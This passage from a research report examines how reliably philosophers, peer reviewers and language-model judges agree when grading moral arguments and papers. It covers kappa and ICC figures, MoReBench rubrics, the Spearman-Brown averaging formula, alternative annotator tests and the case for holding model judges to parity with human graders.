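| Shared criteria | A form, and seldom any practice | A rubric and practice examples, if the researcher supplies them | Higher |
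| Who reads what | Different people for each manuscript | The same few people for every argument | Higher |

Unlike a peer reviewer, a grader of moral arguments does not have to predict whether a piece will influence the field or suit a journal's readers. This should raise agreement only slightly, because reviewers at *SciPost Physics* agreed about validity hardly more than about originality. Length probably matters more, because two graders can both check every step of a 500-word argument, while two reviewers of a long manuscript may concentrate on different parts.

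A narrower spread of quality among the arguments could cancel all these gains. In the running example, suppose short texts and a shared rubric halve the graders' variance from 2 to 1. If the arguments vary in quality as much as the manuscripts did, the ICC rises from 0.33 to 0.50. If they all come from one model and their quality has half that variance, the ICC stays at 0.33. A set of arguments by schoolchildren, undergraduates and philosophers, with each group averaging two points more than the one before, would have an ICC of about 0.79 with the same graders.

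Hiring specialists in ethics may not make graders agree more. Hesselberg and colleagues expected reviewers chosen for their expertise in a proposal's subject to agree more than other reviewers, but the experts' scores were further apart, by about 15% of the average disagreement. Disagreement was also larger for humanities proposals than for those in any other research area, exceeding that for mathematics and the natural sciences by about 13% of the average. This qualifies the Australian and Austrian findings that humanities reviewers agree at least as well as scientists, although the Norwegian comparison is in points on the scale, which is not a measure of reliability.

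### Two experts with the same rubric

Chiu and colleagues (2025) measured how closely experts agree when they grade moral reasoning one criterion at a time. Their benchmark for testing language models, *MoReBench*, contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with a rubric of 20 to 49 criteria, for a total of 23,018 criteria.

Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy. About 64% had a doctorate, in some cases in law, and the rest had a lower degree and relevant professional experience. More than four fifths came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

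One expert wrote the rubric for each dilemma and gave every criterion a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert edited the draft, and the research team reviewed the result. In one dilemma, a climber on a Himalayan expedition shows early signs of altitude sickness, and the leader must decide whether to continue towards a summit where the team could collect valuable medical data. A response earns credit for weighing at least two competing values (+3) and for noting that the sick climber is the strongest in the team (+2). It loses credit for recommending that the team leave the climber behind with a colleague (−3).

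To test agreement, Chiu and colleagues sampled 100 dilemmas and had three language models respond to each. Two experts independently judged whether each response met each criterion, which produced 7,176 pairs of verdicts. Their kappa was 0.75. Chiu and colleagues call this excellent agreement, though it is "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale. The experts disagreed a quarter as often as chance would predict. If they judged that responses met 50% to 70% of the criteria, they disagreed on roughly three of the 24 criteria for a typical response.

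This kappa may overstate how well the experts could tell better responses from worse ones, because it pools all the criteria. Some criteria, such as summarising the dilemma, are easy to meet, while hardly any response will meet others, such as recommending that a sick climber be abandoned. Suppose responses meet half the criteria 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Two graders who ignored the responses and guessed at those rates would agree on 82% of verdicts. Chance agreement for the pooled verdicts is 50%, so the pooled kappa would be 0.64, even though kappa for each criterion would be zero. The experts in MoReBench surely did not guess, but a researcher who repeats the test should also report how closely the two graders' total scores agree among responses to the same dilemma.

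### What the rubric had already decided

A kappa of 0.75 is consistent with the peer-review figures, because the two experts did not have to make the judgements on which reviewers most often differ. Somebody else had already decided which considerations a good response should mention and how much each was worth. Journal reviewers make those decisions alone, as does a philosopher who gives an argument 5 out of 7.

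The procedure for writing rubrics also removed some likely causes of disagreement. The first expert had to make the rubric as neutral as possible between moral theories. The second had to delete criteria that assumed claims many moral philosophers reject, and reword vague ones until a grader could answer them with yes or no. The second expert worked from the first one's draft, so their final agreement does not show how similar two independently written rubrics would be.

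The two kinds of figure are easy to reconcile. Suppose two philosophers each write a private list of 20 equally important criteria and score arguments by counting how many criteria each argument meets. If the lists share 8 criteria, and whether an argument meets one criterion is independent of whether it meets any other, their scores will correlate at 0.4 even if neither philosopher ever misapplies a criterion. If their verdicts on the shared criteria correlate at 0.75, the correlation between their scores falls to 0.3, the same as the peer-review baseline. In practice, good arguments tend to meet many criteria at once, so the same overlap would produce a somewhat higher correlation.

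Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, provide some evidence about overlap, though between experts and language models, not between two experts. They gave models the same instructions for writing rubrics as the experts. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, rubrics from three leading models captured 84 to 89% of the content of the experts' rubrics, according to a language model that compared them. The comparison was probably lenient, because rubrics from four much smaller models captured 81 to 86%.

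Even when two criteria make much the same moral point, their wording can change the verdict. Zhu and Lazar matched 5,181 pairs of human and model criteria and had both criteria in each pair applied to the same response. The verdicts differed in 17% of pairs. Responses met 81% of the human criteria and 89% of the matching model criteria, and these rates imply a kappa of only 0.32. Some pairs were only loosely matched, but kappa was still only 0.44 among the 275 pairs with the closest wording. Both kappas are low partly because responses met most criteria.

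The human criteria were often stricter because they added conditions. One philosopher may accept an argument that mentions the patient's fear of dying, while another wants it to explain how that fear should affect the doctor's decision. Both would list fear as a relevant consideration but give different verdicts.

Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the human criteria break the benchmark's own rule that a criterion should describe something most good responses would contain, whatever their line of argument. They used the language model GPT-5.4 to check 11,450 criteria and propose new wording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro to review the proposals. The two models rewrote 5,043 criteria, or 44%. The average score of the 13 models tested then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

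The 44% is GPT-5.4's count, not one that philosophers have confirmed, and Zhu and Lazar chose that model because it was the strictest of three candidates. A more general criterion is also easier to meet, so scores would have risen even if nothing had been wrong with the original wording. The result still shows that a response's absolute score depends heavily on how strictly the rubric is worded. The order of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.96 between their scores before and after. Wording therefore matters much more to a researcher who sets a pass mark than to one who only ranks models.

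High agreement between graders cannot reveal an unfairly narrow criterion, because two experts who apply it will both mark down the same good response. Rewriting the criteria also may not improve agreement as measured by kappa. Two small models both met 3,780 of the 4,581 rewritten criteria with positive weights. When nearly every response passes, graders agree more often, but their kappa may fall.

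### Overall quality and essay marks

Neither study measured agreement on the overall quality of a moral argument or on marks for philosophy essays. Lee cites a textbook figure of about 0.6 for single-rater reliability on essays in general. Marks for philosophy essays could plausibly be about as reliable if the markers share a marking scheme and the students vary widely in ability.

Range restriction could still make such markers appear to agree no more than peer reviewers do. If they graded moral arguments whose quality had a quarter of the variance of the essays' quality, their ICC would fall from 0.6 to 0.27.

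The nine trained judges who rated health-science review articles had an ICC of 0.71 on overall quality, which is another useful precedent. But they were assessing research methods, and experts have more settled standards for those than for how much weight to give a patient's autonomy.

### Averaging several graders

A researcher can improve the reliability of the final scores without persuading any grader to change their mind. The Spearman-Brown formula follows from the definition of the ICC. Let T be the variance from differences between arguments and N the variance from graders. For one grader,

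R = T / (T + N)

Averaging k graders leaves T unchanged, because they all read the same arguments. If their errors are independent and equally large, the variance from graders falls to N/k. The reliability of the average is then

panel reliability = T / (T + N/k) = kT / (kT + N)

Dividing the top and bottom by T + N turns T into R and N into 1 − R:

panel reliability = k × R / (k × R + 1 − R) = k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R)

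Solving for k gives the number of graders needed to reach a target reliability P:

k = P × (1 − R) / (R × (1 − P))

If a single grader's reliability equals the average ICC of 0.34 for journal reviewers, the average score of three graders has a reliability of 1.02 / 1.68, or 0.61, and the average of eight has a reliability of 0.80. If a single grader's reliability is only 0.17, reaching 0.80 would take twenty graders.

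| One grader | Three | Five | Eight | Twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The first few graders add the most reliability. Raising single-rater reliability from 0.34 to 0.60 also reduces the number of graders needed for a combined reliability of 0.80 from eight to three.

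The 0.17 is a kappa for pass or fail verdicts. The formula still works approximately if the researcher scores each argument by the share of graders who pass it, because kappa and the ICC are nearly equal when raters pass similar numbers of arguments. Reducing that share to a majority verdict discards information. If the panels' scores follow a bell curve and have a reliability of 0.80, and each panel passes the half of the arguments it scores highest, the kappa between two panels' verdicts would be only about 0.59.

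### Training

In *Grant Peer Review*, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) report that very little training greatly increased agreement among reviewers. They randomly assigned 75 professors of public health to watch either an 11-minute video about the NIH's nine-point scale or no video. The ICC was 0.89 among those who watched and 0.61 among those who did not. Training helped experienced reviewers, who had served on 19 review panels on average, as well as novices.

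However, the professors scored four one-sentence descriptions from the NIH's scoring guide, not actual proposals. They had to supply the number that the guide assigns to each description, such as a strong proposal with "numerous minor weaknesses". Those with training chose the right number 74% of the time, and the others 35%. Sattler and colleagues call their results a likely best case. The agreement estimates are also imprecise because they rest on only four descriptions, and their 95% confidence intervals (0.71 to 0.99 and 0.32 to 0.96) overlap considerably.

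The experiment shows that a short briefing can remove much of the disagreement about what the numbers mean, but such a briefing would not help two philosophers agree on whether an argument has a real weakness.

Trials at journals have mostly found that training does little to improve the quality of reviews. Boudreau describes two experiments at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* in which editors sent reviewers written feedback, and a third in which experienced reviewers mentored new ones. In the mentoring trial, 50 new reviewers either worked as usual or discussed each of their first three reviews with a mentor. Editors rated the mentored group's reviews 3.5 out of 5 on average and the other group's 3.4. None of these trials measured whether reviewers agreed more, so training might have brought their verdicts closer together without improving their reports.

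Boudreau reports that in a trial at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, a face-to-face workshop produced no detectable improvement in reviews. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports that reviewers who instead used a self-taught electronic package identified more errors and rejected more manuscripts, though the benefit did not seem to last. In Löwe's model, better detection of errors raises kappa only a little when reviewers decide the remaining cases by taste. If training helps graders catch more equivocations, researchers should therefore not expect agreement on overall scores to rise much.

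Removing unusual graders is not a promising alternative. Hesselberg and colleagues found that stable differences between reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in how far scores were from an application's average. Few reviewers consistently gave scores far from their colleagues' scores. They conclude that clearer criteria and more structured reviews are more promising than trying to change reviewers' behaviour, though they expect only incremental gains.

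### Discussion

Discussion brings panel members' scores closer together but changes few funding decisions. *NIH peer review* reports that reviewers' scores varied considerably less after panel meetings than before. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10 to 13% of proposals across the funding line.

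Separate panels do not seem to reach the same scores. Boudreau describes a 2012 experiment by Mikael Fogelholm and colleagues at the Academy of Finland, a research funder. They paired 30 reviewers by expertise and randomly split the pairs between two panels, which assessed the same 65 proposals. In each panel, two reviewers independently scored each proposal on a six-point scale. The whole panel then discussed it and agreed on a final score.

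| Comparison between the two panels | Score after discussion | Average of the two earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Proposals at least two points apart | 26% | 14% |
| Same verdict on whether to fund | 64.6% | 69.2% |

Discussion therefore did no better than simple averaging on any of these measures. The kappas are imprecise because there were only 65 proposals. The confidence interval for averaging runs from 0 to 0.46, so discussion could still have a moderate benefit. The difference in the second row may also be partly an artefact, because averages tend to be nearer the middle of the scale and so seldom differ by much.

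*What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* quotes the Finnish figure of 0.23 as an inter-rater reliability, alongside single-rater figures from Australia, but Boudreau describes the Finnish figure as a comparison between panels. If 0.23 is the reliability of the average of two reviewers, a single reviewer's reliability is only about 0.13 by the Spearman-Brown formula.

*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a European Union fellowship scheme, likewise reports that in earlier research on panels, discussion reduced disagreement between members but did not make the final score more reliable. In the fellowship scheme, reviewers agreed closely even before they met. The study attributes this partly to the high quality of the proposals, which generally received high scores. When most scores are high, reviewers can easily give similar scores, so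 their agreement does not show that they could reliably tell the proposals apart.

An extreme case of deference shows how this can happen. Suppose two philosophers with a single-rater reliability of one third discuss each argument, and one of them always adopts the other's score. Their final scores will match perfectly. But a second pair that works the same way will agree with the first only as well as two individuals would, at 0.33. If both pairs had averaged their independent scores, the figure would have been 0.50.

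Graders avoid this problem if they discuss only practice arguments. They can agree on whether an argument must answer an objection or only mention it, then each score the real arguments independently.

### Plausible ranges by task

The inferred ranges below are rough judgements, not confidence intervals. "Mixed" means that the arguments vary about as much as student essays do. The figures for three graders assume that the graders' errors are independent.

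| Task | One grader | Average of three | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a response meets a given rubric criterion | kappa 0.75 | – | Measured by Chiu and colleagues, with all criteria pooled |
| Apply two authors' wordings of a similar moral point | kappa 0.32 to 0.44 | – | Calculated from Zhu and Lazar; a language model gave the verdicts |
| Match a description of quality to a number | ICC 0.61 untrained, 0.89 trained | – | Measured by Sattler and colleagues on four descriptions |
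| Mark philosophy essays | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.75 to 0.88 | Inferred from essays in general |
| Score the overall quality of mixed moral arguments, with a shared rubric and practice | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.75 to 0.88 | Inferred from essay marking and the trained judges of review articles |
| Score the overall quality of mixed moral arguments, without a rubric | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.56 to 0.75 | Inferred from peer review, allowing for shorter texts |
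| Score the overall quality of one model's answers, without a rubric | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.25 to 0.56 | Inferred from peer review and range restriction |
| Judge how much a consideration matters, without a rubric | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.25 to 0.67 | Inferred, with least confidence, from reviewers' ratings of importance |

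## Comparing a model judge with human graders

The ranges above suggest how closely philosophers might agree, but researchers cannot use them to test a model judge, because agreement depends on the arguments as well as the judge. The model and the philosophers have to score the same arguments.

### The basic comparison

The procedure has four steps:

1. At least three philosophers independently score the same arguments, perhaps a hundred of them. The model scores them too, from the same instructions.
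2. The researcher computes the agreement between each pair of philosophers and averages the results.
3. The researcher computes the model's agreement with each philosopher, using the same statistic, and averages those results.
4. The researcher estimates how uncertain the difference between the two averages is.

In place of the third step, many studies compare the model with the humans' average or majority verdict. This makes the model look better than it is if the researcher then compares the result with the agreement between two individuals. If single-rater reliability is 0.34, a model exactly as good as one philosopher will correlate at 0.34 with each of them but at 0.45 with the average of three, because the average contains less noise.

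The fourth step matters because a hundred arguments give only a rough estimate. A correlation of 0.34 between two philosophers would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.15 to 0.50. To find the interval for the difference, the researcher can draw a hundred arguments at random from the original hundred, allowing repeats, and recompute both averages. After a thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. This interval accounts only for chance in which arguments were selected. Three other philosophers might have agreed with the model to a different degree, and the researcher would have to recruit them to find out.

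### The alternative annotator test

Even a precisely measured difference doesn't establish whether the model is good enough to use. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a rule for deciding this, which requires at least three human graders and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out each grader in turn and compares how close that grader and the model are to the remaining graders. Suppose three philosophers give an argument 5, 4 and 2 out of 7, and the model gives it 4. When the first philosopher is left out, the model's 4 is closer than that philosopher's 5 to the remaining scores of 4 and 2. The researcher then calculates how often, across all the arguments, the model and the philosopher were each at least as close as the other. The model beats that philosopher if its rate is significantly higher than the philosopher's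 rate minus a margin. It passes the test if it beats at least half of the graders, after a correction for running several tests at once.

The margin accounts for a model being cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers, so the test is easier to pass when the model would replace philosophers than when it would replace untrained graders. Compared with each philosopher on 100 arguments, a model could be further from the other graders on 20, closer on 12 and equally close on the rest, and still pass. A model that passes is an acceptable substitute given its lower cost, but it may not be as good as a philosopher.

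Calderon and colleagues ran the test on six models from 2024, using ten datasets. At least one model passed on eight of the datasets, and on a ninth when the prompt included four scored examples. The dataset closest to moral argument contains experts' ratings of the emotional support that language models give queer teenagers. GPT-4o passed overall on this dataset, but every model failed on four of the ten aspects the experts rated. Those four often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

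A model can also fail the test because the graders disagree too much. It is then hard to tell whether the model or a given grader is closer to the other graders, so the test rarely finds a significant win for the model. In a follow-up paper, *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) recommend testing a model only where human agreement is at least 0.2. Philosophers would fall short of that if they agreed on pass or fail verdicts no better than journal reviewers do, with a kappa of 0.17.

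The newer test also works when different people grade different items. It repeatedly draws three human scores for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the trio falls. By default, the test allows disagreement to rise by up to a tenth. If philosophers agree at 0.34, agreement within the trio can fall to about 0.27. One of the three pairs still consists of two philosophers, so a model that agreed with each of them at only 0.25 could pass if enough arguments are graded.

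Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each used its best prompt, and success depended mainly on the task. The researchers warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a minority of graders, and suggest running the test separately for each group. A researcher with three utilitarian and three Kantian graders could then check whether the model is a fair substitute for both groups.

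### Why matching a human is not the ceiling

Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge on their test gives the average of the graders' scores, or their majority verdict. Such a judge agrees with individual philosophers more closely than they agree with one another, so a model that only matches the philosophers' level of agreement with one another can still improve.

A model judge's correlation with philosophers' scores can be no higher than the square root of those scores' reliability. Two philosophers' scores correlate at only R, the single-rater reliability, because both contain personal deviations from the assessment that all the philosophers share. If those deviations are independent, a judge that reported the shared assessment exactly would correlate with one philosopher at √R, and with the average of several at the square root of that average's reliability.

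If R is 0.34, this ceiling is √0.34, or 0.58, for one philosopher. The average of three philosophers has a reliability of 0.61, so the ceiling is 0.78. The table shows what lower correlations imply.

| Model's correlation with one philosopher | With the average of three | With the shared assessment | Philosophers whose average would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 1.7 |
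| 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 2.9 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 5.4 |
| 0.58 | 0.78 | 1.00 | unlimited |

A model that scores 0.40 beats the human baseline of 0.34, but the average of two philosophers' grades would be a better judge. The third column is the first divided by √R, which is called the correction for attenuation. The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of R. If R could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.50, the ceiling, √R, could be from 0.39 to 0.71.

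The philosophers' shared assessment may be wrong. If all three overlook an equivocation, a model that catches it will agree with them less. A model can also exceed the ceiling without being a better judge, by learning one person's tastes. If a philosopher's two sets of scores correlate at 0.8, as in the earlier example, a model trained on those scores could reach a correlation of √0.8, or about 0.89, with that philosopher's scores. The researcher should therefore test the model on philosophers whose scores it has not seen.

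### Model judges of moral reasoning

*MoReBench* directly tests model judges on moral reasoning. Chiu and colleagues asked language models whether each response met each rubric criterion, and compared their answers with the verdicts of one of two experts, chosen at random. The best judge, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, had a macro-F1 of 77.5%. The two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.75, but kappa and macro-F1 are different measures, so the similar numbers don't show that the judge matched the experts' level of agreement.

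They are on different scales. F1 measures how well a judge and an expert agree on one verdict, such as "met":

F1 = 2A / (2A + D)

Here A is the share of cases in which both give that verdict and D is the share in which they disagree. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". If the judge and the expert both say "met" in a share q of cases, their disagreements split evenly in the two directions, and A is q − D/2 for "met" and 1 − q − D/2 for "not met". The two F1 scores are then 1 − D/(2q) and 1 − D/(2(1 − q)), and their average is

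macro-F1 = 1 − D / (4q(1 − q))

Two raters who said "met" at random at the rate q would disagree in 2q(1 − q) of cases, so that

κ = 1 − D / (2q(1 − q))

and therefore

macro-F1 = (1 + κ) / 2

A judge that guesses at random, but gives each label as often as it actually occurs, scores 50% on macro-F1 and zero on kappa. GPT-5's macro-F1 of 77.5% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.55, and the experts' kappa of 0.75 corresponds to a macro-F1 of 87.5%.

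The conversion assumes that the judge and the expert mark criteria as met equally often, but the result changes little if they don't. If the expert passed 60% of criteria and the judge 75%, the judge's kappa would be 0.56 instead of 0.55. A more serious problem is that Chiu and colleagues report each judge's lowest score across five overlapping categories: responses from each of three models, dilemmas in which the model advises someone, and dilemmas in which it acts on its own. The experts' kappa covers all the responses together. GPT-5's overall kappa must be at least slightly higher than 0.55 unless it did equally badly in every category, so the real gap between judge and experts is probably smaller than 0.20.

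Even a perfect judge would not reach a kappa of 1 with a single expert, because experts make errors. If half the criteria are met, and the experts err independently and equally often in both directions, the highest possible kappa is √0.75, or 0.87. Under these assumptions, each expert would disagree with the shared verdict on about 7% of criteria, and GPT-5 would disagree with it on about 18%.

The twelve model judges that Chiu and colleagues list score between 73.7% and 77.5%, which corresponds to kappas of 0.47 to 0.55. A category with a third of the 7,176 verdicts has a margin of error of nearly two points, so the order of the judges is uncertain. Chiu and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b for the rest of their work because it scored 76.3% and cost $1.91 to run, versus $156 for GPT-5. All twelve models date from 2025, so a researcher should repeat the test with current models before concluding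 that model judges lag behind experts.

Chiu and colleagues also checked whether scores from the judge, gpt-oss-120b, reflect the quality of arguments. Six experts wrote deliberately poor, middling and good arguments of about 500 words on 30 dilemmas, and the judge's scores for the three levels differed significantly. Five other experts wrote good arguments for the opposite conclusions. These averaged 0.55, compared with 0.53 for the first group's good arguments, so the judge did not noticeably favour one side. However, it is easier to recognise a deliberately poor argument than to spot the ordinary weaknesses in a competent one, and 30 dilemmas are too few to rule out a modest bias.

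### AI reviewers of scientific papers

Models and human graders can be compared on peer review itself, where nobody supplies a detailed rubric. In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) had five models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025. They measured agreement on ratings with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that suits ordered scales and any number of raters.

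| Ratings compared | ICLR | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers with each other | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 with the human reviewers | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| OpenReviewer, a model trained on reviews | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

GPT-5 matched the human baseline. If these figures describe agreement between the model and one reviewer, even a perfect judge would reach only about 0.58 and 0.49, so GPT-5 was roughly as good as one reviewer and far from perfect.

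Żurawicki and colleagues also ran each model with two differently worded prompts. GPT-5's two sets of ratings agreed at 0.76 for ICLR and 0.47 for NeurIPS. For every other model, agreement was near zero or negative, which suggests that the prompt's wording influenced the ratings more than the paper being rated did. A researcher could run this check before hiring any human graders.

*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) compared models with a conference's final decisions instead of with individual reviewers. Its system correctly predicted acceptance or rejection for 81.8% of 1,963 submissions to ICLR 2025, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer. Their macro-F1 scores were 79.3% and 83.8%, which correspond to kappas of about 0.59 and 0.68.

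Both sides had an advantage in this comparison. The human reviewers had helped make the decisions that served as the answer key. The system combined reviews from several simulated reviewers, such as a "theorist" and an "empiricist", and the best single one was right only 72% of the time. One model prompted once would have done much worse than the average human reviewer.

A model and a human reviewer can reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) therefore had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by evidence. On a composite of the three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, while the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. GPT-5.2 made more incorrect criticisms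 than that reviewer, but its correct ones were more often important and well supported.

The format probably helped the models. They could make at most five criticisms per paper and had to support each with quotations. The human reviewers averaged nearly nine and had written for editors who did not ask for such evidence. About a quarter of the models' criticisms had no counterpart in any human review. The models' typical mistakes included not knowing a subfield's methods, losing track of long papers and treating minor issues as serious. Two AI reviewers also overlapped much more than two human reviewers did (21% against 3%), which matters when averaging several models.

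An ordinary comparison of scores would have given the model no credit for those additional criticisms, because it measures only agreement with people. A researcher could adapt this design by having philosophers rate each of a model's objections to a moral argument alongside objections from other philosophers, all in the same format, without telling the raters who wrote which.

### Expert scores by field, including philosophy

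Mike Thelwall, an information scientist, and his colleagues compared ChatGPT with the experts of the UK's Research Excellence Framework in all 34 of its fields. In *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?*, Thelwall and Yaghi (2024) took up to 200 articles per field, half from departments with the highest average scores and half from the lowest. GPT-4o mini scored each title and abstract 30 times. The Framework's scores for individual articles had been destroyed, so they correlated the model's average with the average score of the author's department.

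The correlation was 0.78 in psychology and 0.08 in philosophy, the lowest positive value of any field. The philosophy figure, based on 200 articles, has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.06 to 0.22, so it is compatible with no relationship. Correlations were generally weakest in the arts and humanities.

This is poor evidence that models cannot judge philosophical arguments. An abstract usually states a paper's thesis and leaves out most of the argument for it, and GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2024. The departmental average is also an imprecise measure of a paper's quality, since good departments submit some weak papers. Thelwall and Yaghi estimated the highest correlation a perfect judge could achieve with that average, and in many scientific fields the model came implausibly close to it. They suggest that strong departments may write more persuasive abstracts.

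Other findings raise the same suspicion. *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025) notes that ChatGPT's scores match expert judgement better when it is given only the title and abstract than when it is given the full text. A judge that was following the argument should do better with the full text. According to *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026), an earlier analysis found that ChatGPT gave higher scores to articles with longer abstracts and to research from certain countries. A researcher can test for one such shortcut by padding some moral arguments and checking whether their scores rise.

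The model's scores for philosophy also had a relatively low correlation with expert scores when it judged departments instead of papers. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.47 for philosophy departments' research environments, while most fields were between 0.65 and 0.80. These scores cover things such as how a department supports its staff, so they have little to do with assessing arguments.

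Thelwall's group has also tested ways to get a usable score from a model. ChatGPT's ratings bunch together, often around 3 on the Framework's four-point scale, so a single rating barely separates one article from the next. Averaging repeated ratings helps because an article that gets a 4 in five runs out of thirty is probably better than one that always gets a 3. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, tested two alternatives on 96,800 articles. Weighting the possible ratings by the model's internal probabilities for them worked best in 24 fields, but in only three of the ten arts and humanities fields. Asking the model to state the probabilities failed because more than half of the replies gave the same four percentages regardless of the article. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) found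 that averaging helped every model tested, while models that reason at length before answering had no clear advantage.

Evidence on how well newer models review whole philosophy papers is anecdotal. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals*, one philosopher described giving Claude Opus 4.6 a draft that ignored a major literature. The model didn't catch this, raised trivial worries and called the paper nearly publishable. Another commenter replied that models do better on narrow tasks, such as extracting an argument's premises and checking whether the conclusion follows, but gave no examples.

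### When human reviewers use AI

All these comparisons depend on the human scores coming from humans. The Daily Nous article describes a doctoral student who received a favourable referee report from a well-known philosophy journal and later concluded that a language model had written it. Automated detectors also classified the report as machine-written, though they are unreliable. Some publishers forbid referees from uploading manuscripts to language models, or from using the models to assess papers at all.

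Reviewers in computer science commonly use language models when writing reviews. The article cites a 2024 study that estimated language models had written 7 to 17% of the sentences in reviews, and Sahu and colleagues cite estimates that 15 to 20% of reviews at some conferences contain AI-assisted text. Żurawicki and colleagues found that ICLR reviews have become harder to read since ChatGPT appeared. The reviews' average score on a standard readability scale, where higher is easier, fell from 42 in 2023 to 34 in 2025.

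Reviewers who take their scores from a model barely change the human baseline, but they can make a model judge look much better than it is. Suppose 17% of reviewers do this, two model scores correlate at 0.76, as GPT-5's do under two prompts, and all other pairs, including a model and a real reviewer, correlate at 0.30. Only 3% of reviewer pairs would consist of two model scores, so agreement between reviewers would rise only to about 0.31. But the model judge would be compared with a copy of itself 17% of the time, so its average agreement with the reviewers would rise to about 0.38, well above the baseline, even though it agrees with real reviewers no better than they agree with each other.

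The example is deliberately severe, since many reviewers who use AI only polish their prose with it and choose the score themselves. But a much milder version of this effect could explain GPT-5's lead over the human reviewers in the *PRAIB* comparison, which is only 0.02.

Most of the studies behind the general baseline of about 0.3 collected their reviews before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so reviewers' use of it does not affect them. To protect new human scores, a researcher can have philosophers grade in a supervised session, or at least ask them not to use AI and pay them enough to read each argument properly. If one philosopher's scores agree far better with a model's than with any colleague's, the researcher should find out why before using them to test that model.

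## Setting the standard a model judge must meet

Suppose a model's scores correlate with each philosopher's at 0.41, while the philosophers' scores correlate with each other at 0.33. The researcher has to decide whether 0.41 is good enough. Some would say it must be, because the model agrees with the philosophers more than they agree with each other. Others would hold a model to a stricter standard than a person, or would not judge it by its agreement with people at all.

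### The parity argument

The case for treating the model like any other grader runs as follows:

1. Researchers accept scores from a single trained philosopher, although a second philosopher's scores would correlate with them at only about 0.3.
2. The model agrees with each philosopher at least that well.
3. Agreement with other experts is the best evidence available that any grader's scores track quality.
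4. Anyone who accepts the philosopher and refuses the model therefore applies a double standard.

Philosophers have debated a similar argument about transparency. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A judge in court can give reasons for a sentence, but those reasons may be a rationalisation, and nobody can inspect what happens in the judge's brain. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that algorithms should have to give the kind of explanation we accept from people, such as how much weight each factor carried. Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues also see a paradox in demanding explanations from algorithms when judges, recruiters and doctors don't have to explain every decision.

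The philosopher Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the transparency argument to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, and if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency. He rejects the second. The argument about agreement has a similar weakness, because a model can match a philosopher's level of agreement and still differ in other ways that matter. For example, a second run of the model may repeat the first run's mistakes, while a second philosopher will make different ones from the first.

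Researchers already use parity with human annotators to justify model judges. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, reports a kappa of 0.71 between its judge and six human annotators on 90 items, within 0.05 of the annotators' kappa with each other. For *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), three graduate students labelled 50 items for each of two tasks. Both model judges passed the alternative annotator test, and the paper calls them reliable substitutes for human annotators.

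Parity with human raters is harder to reach when the raters agree more. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 model-written responses, and their ratings correlated at 0.967 on average, so a model would have to be excellent to match them. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, three annotators agreed on the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning at an alpha of only 0.09. Three model judges agreed with each other at 0.41, but each correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the annotators' average. The study warns against using such judges as drop-in substitutes for human annotators. Yet if single-rater reliability is 0.09, another human annotator would correlate with that average at only about 0.14, so all three models would pass a parity test. Legal reasoning resembles moral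 argument more than most tasks do, and when human graders agree this little, a researcher learns almost nothing from a model passing the test.

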